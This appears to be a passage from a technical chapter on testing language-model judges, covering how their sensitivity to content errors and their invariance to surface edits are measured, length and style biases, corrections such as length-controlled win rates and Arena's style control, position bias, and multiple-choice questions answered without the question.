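R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], where T is a content edit

Suppose a developer makes three surface edits and three content edits to each of 20 summaries, which gives 60 pairs of each kind. The people checking them reject six of the surface edits and ten of the content edits. The judge keeps its verdict on 51 of the remaining 54 surface pairs and changes it on 16 of the remaining 50 content pairs:

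S = 51 / 54 = 0.94

R = 16 / 50 = 0.32

This judge is very steady, but it misses about two-thirds of the errors. The formula for R also counts changes in the wrong direction. If the judge raised its mark after two of the 16 errors, counting only lowered marks would give an R of 14 / 50, or 0.28.

With only 50 pairs, a 95% interval for R would be wide, from about 0.19 to 0.45, even if the pairs were independent. They aren't, because several come from the same summary. Chen and colleagues, whose audit of label sets appeared in the last section, therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole original texts. They also recommend giving each original equal weight. Otherwise a text with many words like "may" and "possibly" would count for more than the rest, because it offers more chances to remove one.

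A high S places no limit on R. A judge that gives every summary 4 out of 5 never changes its verdict after an edit, so it has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. More generally, for any numbers s and r from 0 to 1, we can define a judge that keeps its verdict with probability s after a surface edit and changes it with probability r after a content edit. We can choose s and r independently because no pair belongs to both groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that years of research on whether judges ignore formatting and length could not, even in principle, have shown that judges notice errors.

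They also argue that no single number can replace the pair, because an average of S and R gives both of these useless judges 0.5. This goes a bit too far, since S + R − 1, which is how much more often the verdict changes after content edits than after surface edits, gives both of them 0. But it doesn't show which fault a judge has. A judge with S = 0.95 and R = 0.30 gets the same 0.25 as one with S = 0.30 and R = 0.95, although the first misses most errors and the second reacts to most format changes.

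Both numbers also depend on what counts as a change of verdict. If any difference in the mark counts, R will be higher and S lower than if only a drop of a whole point counts. To compare judges fairly, a developer has to set each judge's cut-off so that all the judges have similar values of S.

### Seven judges and 342 edits

Chen and colleagues ran this test on single sentences about scientific findings. The criterion was that a sentence should not claim more than its evidence supports. One language model edited the sentences and another checked the edits for unwanted changes. Three people then decided whether either version went beyond the evidence, without knowing which was the original. The model judges came from different model families than the models that made and checked the edits.

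The researchers gave people the final say because a test filtered by a language model would have contained only the errors that language models already detect. An earlier version kept a content edit only if a language model classified it as making the claim broader or stronger. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more confident, each time identifying the change but labeling it unimportant.

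The three annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two agreed 85% of the time on average. Chen and colleagues removed the pairs that failed the check, which left 246 content edits and 96 surface edits. They collected graded scores from seven judges and chose cut-offs that gave every judge an S of at least 0.90. S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the content edits, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9%.

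Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the least consistent judge. When it graded an item twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time, so some of its apparent sensitivity could be noise. Most of that sensitivity is probably real, though, because noise would also affect surface edits, and its verdict changed on only about 8% of those.

Some content edits widened a claim to cover more cases, and others strengthened it by making it more confident about the same cases. In one example, the claim that "the method may improve performance in this basin" is widened to cover all basins, or strengthened to state that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. The table shows how often each edit changed the verdict, averaged over the seven judges.

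| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Wider | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Wider | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Stronger | 37.9% |
| Turn one observation into a general rule | Wider | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Wider | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "markedly" | Stronger | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Stronger | 21.0% |
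| Reorder clauses | Surface | 8.4% |
| Make the wording more formal | Surface | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Surface | 2.9% |

Overall, the judges noticed 38.3% of the widened claims and 26.2% of the strengthened ones, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges noticed widened claims more often, although the gap for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 points. Resampling the original sentences gave a range of 5.2 to 18.9 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points and had said in advance that they would treat anything below 10 as a refutation, so the result only narrowly passed their test.

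The boundary between the two kinds is also debatable. Removing the condition under which an effect occurred is listed as strengthening, but it arguably widens the claim, and judges noticed it about as often as they noticed the wider claims. Moving it to the other group would increase the gap to about 16 points, but a regrouping made after seeing the results is weaker evidence than the original division.

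The 21% for hedges is the most worrying figure for summarisation. Phrases such as "may" and "in some patients" are easy to cut when a summary has to be short, and without them the summary makes stronger claims than its source. If judges of medical notes were equally insensitive to this error, a high faithfulness score would be little evidence that the summaries were free of it.

The 0.319 figure does not establish the sensitivity of judge models in general. The sentences were not summaries, the results for the four subject domains appear only as pooled figures, and most of the judges were small or cheap models. A stronger judge might do much better. According to the paper's abstract, widening and strengthening respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, which would explain an earlier finding that such instructions made overgeneralisation worse. But the researchers state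 in the body of the paper that they have not measured this.

### When padding adds a claim

The best-known complaint about judge models is that they reward length, so the obvious surface edit is to add words without adding content. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of doing this but had to exclude both from the results.

The model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which added claims that were not in the evidence. For 31 of the first 46 length edits, most annotators said that one version claimed more than the other. Three rounds of better instructions to the model did not solve the problem, but a simple program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the number to five out of 46.

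The annotators still disagreed about the rest. One thought that explaining a term changed the claim in 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two hardly ever thought so. For example, "aerosols" became "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Chen and colleagues treat this as a more precise name for the same thing, but the dissenter's objection is reasonable. Sea salt and desert dust also form aerosols, so "artificially designed" is a new claim unless the source already makes clear which aerosols are meant.

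Agreement was 0.69 on padding and 0.40 on added explanations, both below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The S of 0.945 is therefore based on changes of format, formality and word order, and does not cover changes in length.

Perhaps no edit changes only a text's length. New words tend to add content, and repeating old ones makes the text tedious, which should affect a judgment of overall quality. But a developer can choose padding that doesn't affect the criterion being judged. Repeating a true sentence can't make a summary less faithful, so it is a fair surface edit for faithfulness, though not for conciseness.

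### Polished ideas and short answers

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested judges on longer texts. They took 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences and had a language model rewrite each in several styles, such as wordier, grander or more confident. In other versions the model changed the substance by adding useful information, removing the supporting detail or introducing a logical flaw. Six judge models scored the versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, with and without background literature.

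The study measures style bias as the average absolute difference between the scores for a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase of it. For the four general-purpose judges, this averaged 0.566 points. These judges gave the higher score to the idea with better substance in an average of 50.4% of pairs, which is the study's counterpart to sensitivity. In pairs where the weaker idea had the more persuasive style, they did so 55.4% of the time on average.

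Both percentages are near the 50% expected from coin tosses, but a tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gave every idea the same score would get 0%. The averages also hide large differences between judges. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B recognised the better substance 86% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 2% of the time. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review scientific papers, came close to never changing its verdict. With a fixed set of background papers, its style bias was only 0.078 points, which would make it one of the best judges in the study on that measure alone, but it got 0% on both of the other measures.

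The figure of 0.566 probably overstates the bias. It includes clarity, which changed the most, by 1.185 points on average, and a long-winded or grandiose version may really be less clear. If the five scores count equally, the other four changed by about 0.41 points on average. Human reviewers also found that 10% of a sample of 40 wordier versions did not keep the same perceived quality, so some of the score changes may have been justified.

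Ji and colleagues treat overconfident wording as style, while Chen and colleagues treat it as content. A judge that scored "will certainly improve" lower than "may improve" would therefore do worse on Ji's test and better on Chen's. Both choices are defensible, because confident wording doesn't make a research idea worse, but it can make a scientific claim false.

An older study put errors and style in direct competition. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and adding factual errors, misspellings or bad grammar. Judges compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The expected share of wins for answer A over answer B is:

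1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| Answer | Words | GPT-4's ratings | Experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | About 100 | 1482 | 1162 |
| Several minor factual errors | About 100 | 1206 | 1024 |
| Correct | About 50 | 1096 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors | About 100 | 861 | 892 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | About 100 | 771 | 1108 |

By this formula, GPT-4 would choose a long answer with several minor errors over a short correct one about 65% of the time, and an answer with major errors over one with bad grammar about 63% of the time. The experts rated the answers in the first pair about equally, and in the second they strongly preferred the one with bad grammar.

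The result for length is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 wrote the short answers separately, so they probably contained less information, and the instructions told judges to consider the level of detail. The result for grammar is harder to justify, since the instructions didn't mention grammar. Asking GPT-4 to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately made it better at penalising factual errors. But this was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and its judgments are poor evidence about judges in use today.

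### Edits that improve a summary by shortening it

Length and quality are easier to separate when the better version is also shorter. OpenAI researchers who trained models to summarise Reddit posts used such comparisons in 2020. They had people make small improvements to existing summaries, then recorded which version other people judged better and which version the reward models used in training scored higher. The table gives the results for the larger of two reward models.

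| Effect of the improvement on length | Reward model preferred it | People preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| Made the summary shorter | 66.0% | 76.2% |

The comparison with people matters because they too were less keen on improvements that shortened a summary. The reward model matched people when an improvement added words but fell ten points behind them when it removed words. (Elsewhere the paper gives 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people, which would be a 14-point difference.) The natural explanation is that the reward model prefers longer summaries.

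The same reward model detected some changes of content very well, preferring the original summary to one that swapped the participants' roles 97.4% of the time. But it preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. These tests already included both surface and content changes, so sensitivity was less neglected than Chen and colleagues suggest. They say that, to their knowledge, earlier work on judges had never measured it.

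### Judges that ignore padding

Other recent studies have found almost no reward for length. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that marks students' short written answers about how they would handle difficult situations at work or in a group. GPT-5 models identify relevant features of each answer, and an ordinary statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 answers and had the system mark them again.

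| Change to the answer | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 words | 3.11 |
| Restate the scenario | 96 words | 3.12 |
| Name the skill that the question tests | 62 words | 3.09 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 107 words | 2.82 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 66 words | 3.28 |

Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but didn't change the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. With an older kind of scoring system, repeating an essay had raised its score by almost a full point on a scale from 1 to 6. The stock sentence promising to be respectful raised scores slightly, but such a promise is arguably relevant to the test, even if the student has memorised it.

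Walsh and Ivan also paired answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same one. The system lowered the scores in both cases, but an answer to the wrong question kept much of its score if it showed the right sort of behaviour. The study covers one system, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test.

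In the largest study, *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine companies, including several released in early 2026. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length of two replies and the judge's verdict on them was below 0.011. They conclude that a preference for length has become a much smaller practical problem, but they warn against assuming the same for other instructions or tasks. They used one set of instructions for comparing two replies and switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it.

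### What could explain the disagreement

Much of the disagreement disappears when invariance and sensitivity are treated as separate numbers. Walsh and Ivan's padding tests and Norman and colleagues' correlations concern invariance, while the most troubling results in Chen and colleagues' study concern sensitivity. A judge that ignores padding completely can still fail to detect that the word "may" has been removed.

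The studies of length conflict, but they measure different things. Norman and colleagues compared existing replies, so their result doesn't show what adding words to a reply would do. A correlation near zero could come from a judge that ignores length, or from one that favours long replies to some questions and short replies to others. Similarly, restating the scenario left the average score in Walsh and Ivan's study unchanged, but some students' scores may have risen while others fell. S would count both kinds of change as failures.

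Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found some evidence that changing a passage's length can raise or lower a model's rating of its relevance. They had four small models judge how relevant passages were to search queries, before and after the passages were rewritten to be longer or shorter. Longer versions tended to get higher ratings if the original rating was low, but sometimes got lower ratings if it was high. Some of this would happen after any rewrite, because Yu and colleagues selected passages by their first rating, and a rating at the bottom of the scale can only go up. Shorter versions got lower ratings more consistently, but they may have lost something relevant, and only a language model had checked that the meaning was the same.

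The instructions probably matter too. Wu and Aji's judges were told to consider detail, which could lead them to reward length, whereas Walsh and Ivan's system looks for specific behaviour and then applies a fixed formula. The information available to the judge also matters. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showing a language-model judge the source raised the share of errors it caught by 32 percentage points.

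The reward model detected 97% of the swapped roles, while Chen and colleagues' judges detected 32% of content edits. The size of the errors could help explain this gap, since swapping two people's roles is a much bigger error than removing a hedge. The scoring format could also contribute. A reward model gives each summary a precise number, so even a tiny difference ranks one above the other, but a judge that uses a coarse scale might detect an error and still give the same mark.

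The way researchers select examples can also make a judge look more sensitive. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), two judge models scored news summaries before and after eight kinds of damaging edit. To trace how an error affects the score inside the model, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the rating changed. This selection suits that purpose, but it makes R equal to 1 by construction, so the sample can't show how often the judges missed an error.

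Judges have improved since 2023, and there is fairly good evidence that modern ones ignore simple padding. The evidence that they notice small changes in meaning is weaker and comes mostly from cheap models and from texts other than summaries. A developer who plans to rely on a particular judge would learn more from testing it on a few hundred edited summaries of the right kind than from any of these averages.

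### What a perfect judge would leave open

A judge with an S and an R of 1 on every possible edit could still give marks that support the wrong claim, because edits to a summary don't change the documents in the test. If those documents are news articles that start with their main points, the judge would rightly give high marks to a program that copies the opening.

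## Correcting for length and format

When a judge gives higher scores to longer or more tidily formatted outputs, a developer has two main remedies. The developer can estimate what the scores would have been if the outputs had been equally long, or make the outputs equally long before they are judged. The statistical remedy takes less work because it uses existing verdicts, but it can remove credit for real quality along with credit for padding.

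### Estimating the score at equal length

The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on human preferences owed part of their success to writing longer summaries. To find out how much, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a rater will prefer. It uses only the identity of the two systems and the ratio of the summaries' lengths:

log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + c × log(length of A / length of B)

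Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero, so the first term gives the estimated preference at equal length. This correction lowered the raters' preference for the models' summaries over human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, but they still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between this model and a same-sized model trained only to imitate human summaries.

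Some of that third may be real improvement. Training on preferences raised coverage more than any other quality, and covering more of a post usually takes more words.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied the same idea to AlpacaEval. Their regression estimates the probability that the judge prefers model m's reply to the reference model b's on instruction x:

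P(m wins) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) × γx]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- The model term, θm − θb, is how much the judge favours one model's replies over the other's when everything else is equal.
- In the length term, d is the difference in length between the two replies, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this model. The function tanh levels off towards 1, so the second extra page counts for less than the first.
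- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the reference model than others. γx is that difficulty, and ψm − ψb is how much it matters to this pair of models.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1.0, the reply is 1.5 standard deviations longer than the reference model's, and the instruction term is 0. The length term is then 1.0 × tanh(1.5), or 0.905, and the three terms add up to 0.505, which gives a win probability of 62%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, which gives 40%, so the model no longer beats the reference model. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is the average of these corrected probabilities over all instructions.

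To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates, in percent, for four of them. GPT-4 Turbo is also the reference model, so it scores 50% with the standard prompt by definition.

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: detailed | Corrected: concise | Corrected: standard | Corrected: detailed |
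|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

A single sentence in the prompt asking for detailed instead of concise answers could raise GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. Correcting for length narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction worked even better for Mixtral, but it only reduced the older GPT-4's gain from detailed answers from 14 points to 12. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the gap grew slightly, although its average win rate also doubled. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful than a terse one.

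Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. That is encouraging, though a difference this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Chatbot Arena is also an odd test of a length correction, because its voters favour long answers too. The higher correlation suggests that the judge model had rewarded length more than people do, but it can't show that the corrected score is free of the preference for length that they share.

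### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later corrected its own votes for length and format. Its standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two models' strengths. LMSYS, the research group that started the site, introduced "style control" in the post *Does style matter?*, which adds four features to this regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

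For each feature, the regression takes the difference between the two answers' values, divides it by their sum, and normalises the result. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 20 / 60, or 0.33. Dividing by the sum makes sense because readers would hardly notice 20 extra tokens in a 500-token answer.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. If two models are equally strong, an answer that is longer by one unit of the normalised difference should win about 56% of the votes. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Presumably answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so a regression without length attributes the effect of length to lists. So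 the size of any one coefficient is a poor guide to how much people like that feature.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. Among 2024 models, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena still uses style control, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has defaulted to rankings without style control since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. Other evaluations evidently cannot simply reuse a length coefficient estimated from ordinary chat.

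In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections, for votes it collects by turning an ongoing chat into a comparison. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. The correction for position is much safer than the one for length, because Arena decides which answer goes on the left, so removing the effect can't take away credit for anything a model did well.

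### Confounders and mediators

Correcting for length can remove an unfair advantage or a real one, depending on how length came to be related to the verdict. A confounder is something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If one system summarised easy articles and another difficult ones, the difficulty of the articles would confound a comparison of their marks, and correcting for it would make the comparison fairer. A mediator is a step through which the cause has its effect. Length is a mediator because a system determines how long its summaries are, and their length affects the judge's verdict.

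Stiennon and colleagues and LMSYS call length a confounder, though LMSYS admits that the definition is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator, which seems right for comparisons of systems on the same tasks. Correcting for a mediator changes what the win rate measures, though neither version is wrong. The raw rate measures how often the judge prefers a system's actual replies, while the corrected rate estimates how often the judge would prefer that system if both wrote equally long replies.

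The second question is also harder to answer than it looks, because something else may make a summary both longer and better. Suppose that two systems write equally good notes for doctors, except that half of system A's notes also give the date of the follow-up appointment. Doctors prefer those notes 80% of the time and have no preference between the others, so A's raw win rate is 65%. The notes with the date are a little longer, so a regression on length alone will attribute all of A's advantage to length and give it a corrected win rate of 50%, as if the date were padding.

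LMSYS gives a similar example, in which a model explains its reasoning step by step and the answer becomes both longer and more likely to be right. LMSYS's data can't separate this effect from a preference for long answers because nobody assigned the lengths at random, so LMSYS says it would like to run randomised trials.

Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard and also corrects for how long an answer takes to load. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) finds that people preferred slower answers, and suggests that they may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. But a model that thinks for longer may also give better answers, and in Scale's data, Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult questions. The correction is fair if the delay itself impressed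 people, but it penalises the model for better answers if the thinking improved them. The votes alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

Scale's data also contain a case in which correcting for format seems clearly right. Scale chose to show people the raw output from each model's programming interface, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently use Markdown, the notation that produces headings and bold text. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from 9th place to 5th. A line in the prompt asking for Markdown might have solved the problem without any statistics.

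### Setting the length in advance

The second remedy avoids the regression by making the summaries equally long. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models each summarise the same 200 recent science articles from the *Guardian*. Four judge models then compared every pair of summaries of the same article.

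The models were asked for summaries 10% as long as the article, but the share of first drafts within a tenth of that target ranged from 60% for GPT-OSS-120b to 7% for GLM-4.5-Air. When the judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

The researchers then enforced the word budget with a program that counted the words in each draft and reported the count, the target and the difference to the model, which tried again until it was close enough. Four of the 800 summaries were still outside the limits after 100 attempts. With the budget enforced, the longer summary won 57% of the decided pairs, and the average difference in length between winner and loser shrank to about one word.

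One extra word is unlikely to explain the remaining seven points above chance. Perhaps a model that wrote slightly better summaries also tended to finish near the top of the permitted range. Similarly, the better models may have written the longer drafts, which could account for part of the original 74%. But most of the advantage disappeared when the same models wrote to the same length, so that part must have depended on the extra words. The experiment doesn't show whether those words were padding or useful content.

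Repeated revision could also have damaged the summaries, because the program checked only their length. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.03 on average) between the number of revisions and how strongly the judges preferred one summary to another, which suggests that revision did little damage. A developer who uses this method should still report how often first drafts met the target, because a user who asks GLM-4.5-Air for 80 words will not have a program that requests up to 100 revisions.

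In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) let summaries vary in length, up to limits of 128 to 384 tokens, and asked raters to treat each summary's length as its budget. Raters comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, for example, had to decide which made better use of its length. With this instruction, length had no significant effect on the raters' judgements of quality, so the researchers saw no need for a statistical correction.

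The instruction is easy to add, and it lets a rater distinguish 100 tokens of padding from 100 tokens of plot, which a regression on length can't do. But it also changes what the rating means, because an excellent 20-word summary of a novel could be rated above a good 200-word one even if most readers would find the longer one more useful. Raters also have to imagine what a good summary of each length would look like, which is probably easier for the trained raters in this study than for casual voters.

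### When the order decides

Removing length as a shortcut can expose another, the order in which the summaries appear. Zarei and colleagues showed each judge every pair of summaries in both orders. A judge that picks the first summary both times, for example, has reversed its verdict. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversals occurred in 24% of the length-controlled pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent, DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing at random would produce reversals in 50% of pairs.

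DeepSeek-V3.1, however, showed a position bias rather than choosing at random. With the article at the top of the prompt, it chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for only 1%. With the article at the bottom, it favoured the second summary. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

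Zarei and colleagues suggest that the judges choose by position when they can't see a difference in quality. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If so, we might expect reversals mainly on pairs of very similar summaries, but the pairs with reversals were hardly more similar than the rest. They reply that nearly all the pairs were close. That may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to test on these data.

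Letting the judge declare a tie, on its own, made the judges less consistent in six of the eight combinations, often because a judge chose a winner in one order and "equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever chose "equal", yet when the article came first, its inconsistency rose from 53% to 70% with the option available.

The researchers got better results by combining the "equal" option with a more structured procedure. The judge compared the summaries separately on consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency, and wrote an analysis for each criterion before choosing. Inconsistency fell by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations, compared with judging by criterion without the analysis or the "equal" option.

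Much of that gain came from judges declining to choose. Under the combined procedure, they answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. A judge that always answered "equal" would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing summaries. The gain also looks larger because it is measured against judging by criterion, which had itself made most of the judges less consistent. With the article first, GPT-4o-mini reversed itself on 28% of pairs when asked only to name the better summary, and was inconsistent on 36% under the combined procedure. The combined procedure did better than the simple question in the other seven combinations, though the comparison is rough because the simple question produces an overall verdict and the combined procedure produces verdicts by criterion.

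Informativeness was the hardest criterion to judge consistently. Even with the full procedure, the median inconsistency was 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. This is unfortunate because summaries are made equally long to find out which one chose its content better. The study also had no human ratings, so it can't show whether the more consistent verdicts were more often right. All four judges are more than a year old. A newer one may be more consistent, and checking this takes only a second run with the summaries swapped.

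### How corrections go wrong

A regression can estimate a system's score at lengths the system has never written. Stiennon and colleagues' scores for news summaries show how wrong such estimates could be. They estimated how much each system's score out of 7 rose with every extra 100 characters. For summaries consisting of the article's first three sentences, the rise was 0.34. Adjusting their length from 475 characters to 314, the average for the reference summaries, lowered their estimated score from 6.23 to 5.68, which is believable.

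The larger of the models that OpenAI had trained on preferences about Reddit posts wrote news summaries that averaged 175 characters and received an average mark of 5.25, with a slope of 0.87 points per 100 characters. Extending that line to 475 characters predicts a mark of 7.9 on a scale that ends at 7. At 314 characters it predicts 6.5, which looks reasonable, but the smaller model's steeper slope predicts 6.8 at that length, which would put the smaller model ahead. Stiennon and colleagues don't draw that conclusion and say only that the models would probably do better with longer summaries. A program that prints corrected scores would report 6.5 and 6.8 without a warning, although 314 characters is more than four standard deviations above either model's average length.

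A developer can catch this by counting how many pairs of summaries are close to equal in length. If 60 of 200 pairs differ in length by less than 10%, the win rate on those 60 is a useful check on the regression. If only three do, the corrected score is mostly an extrapolation from pairs of unequal length.

Someone can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the reference model's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the model lost when its replies were short and won when they were not, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates on longer and shorter replies, was far easier to exploit.

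Corrections can therefore reward brevity. The length adjustment also helped the fixed reply that beat real models on AlpacaEval, and RewardBench's attempt to stop long replies from winning gave short ones an advantage. But corrections don't seem to reward brevity much when nobody is trying to cheat. In the test with concise and detailed prompts, all six models had a lower corrected win rate with the concise prompt than with the standard one.

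Correcting for length and formatting leaves the effects of other style features in the score. Arena's researchers used a language model to sort answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that cheerful answers gained votes and neutral ones lost them, even with length and formatting in the regression. When the researchers added tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Confident wording, flattery and impressive vocabulary could also influence votes.

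The more features a correction includes, the more likely it is that one of them is a proxy for quality. For example, an answer may be cheerful because it solved the problem, so correcting for cheerfulness could also remove credit for the solution. Measuring substance directly avoids this problem. Arena's *Product Changelog* announces a ranking by factual accuracy, added in July 2026 alongside the preference rankings.

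### Choosing a remedy

The choice of method depends mainly on the claim and on whether the developer can still change the outputs. A length budget is best when the claim already includes a length, as with the doctors' notes of at most 250 words. Every system gets the same limit, and if one uses only 150 words and leaves out the follow-up, it should lose, with no correction for length. If the claim is instead that a system is better at choosing what to include, a maximum isn't enough. The developer should require notes of, say, 225 to 250 words and repeat the test at a second length, such as 100 words, because a different system may win there.

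Regression is more suitable when the votes already exist, or when a fixed length would spoil the task. For example, planning a wedding takes a much longer answer than naming the capital of France. The corrected score should then appear next to the raw one, as it does on Arena. If both scores give the same ranking, length probably doesn't affect the conclusion much. If the rankings differ, the developer can have both systems answer a hundred of the tasks again at equal length and see which ranking holds up.

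Evaluators can also correct for formatting, for example by converting every summary to plain text before judging. This removes headings and bold type, which is fair when the claim is that the summaries are faithful, but not when the claim is that they help students revise, because the formatting may be part of what helps.

For some claims, correcting for length and format is inappropriate. A company that wants to know which of two systems its customers will choose should use the raw preferences, because its customers will see the answers at full length. It should still show raters each pair in both orders, because customers will not see the two answers side by side with one next to the source.

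## Right answers and passed tests without the skill

Exams with answer keys and coding tests that run the code need no judge model, so headings and padding can't raise the score. But an answer key checks only the final answer, which a system can often reach without the skill the test is meant to measure. The no-skill baselines used for summaries have counterparts here that are even easier to run. A developer can hide the question, replace it with one the system has never seen, or submit nothing.

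### Answering without the question

A model that sees only the four answer options, without the question, should score about 25%, the same as guessing. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested this on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for prospective appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, saw each set of options in eight random orders and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, while guessing would probably not do so for even one question in the exam.

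One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong answers is "various everyday transactions". Only the first is a phrase from the civil code, so someone who knows the code can choose between the two without reading the question.

Deleting the questions that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that a stronger model can still answer that way. Ovcharov removed those that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, and Haiku's score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%. But GPT-5.6, a stronger model not used in the selection, got 51.5% of them right without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar failure for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. A model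 trained on the options alone scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, a filtered version that had seemed harder to guess.

A model can also score above chance by favoring one answer position. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A on 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, because A was correct more often than the other letters. Ovcharov therefore put the correct answer in each of the four positions, so that a model that ignores the content would average exactly 25%. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above that and three other models 8 to 24 points above, while the remaining 14 stayed within about three points of 25%.

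Whether this is a flaw depends on which capability is claimed. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) argues that answering correctly without seeing the question sometimes takes real skill, such as working out what the question must have been. GPT-5.6 probably used some knowledge of Ukrainian law. Ovcharov found no sign that it had memorised the exam, and a program that searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' opening words picked the right answer only 12.8% of the time. Picking the real legal rule is decent evidence that a model knows the law, but not that it can apply the law to a question.

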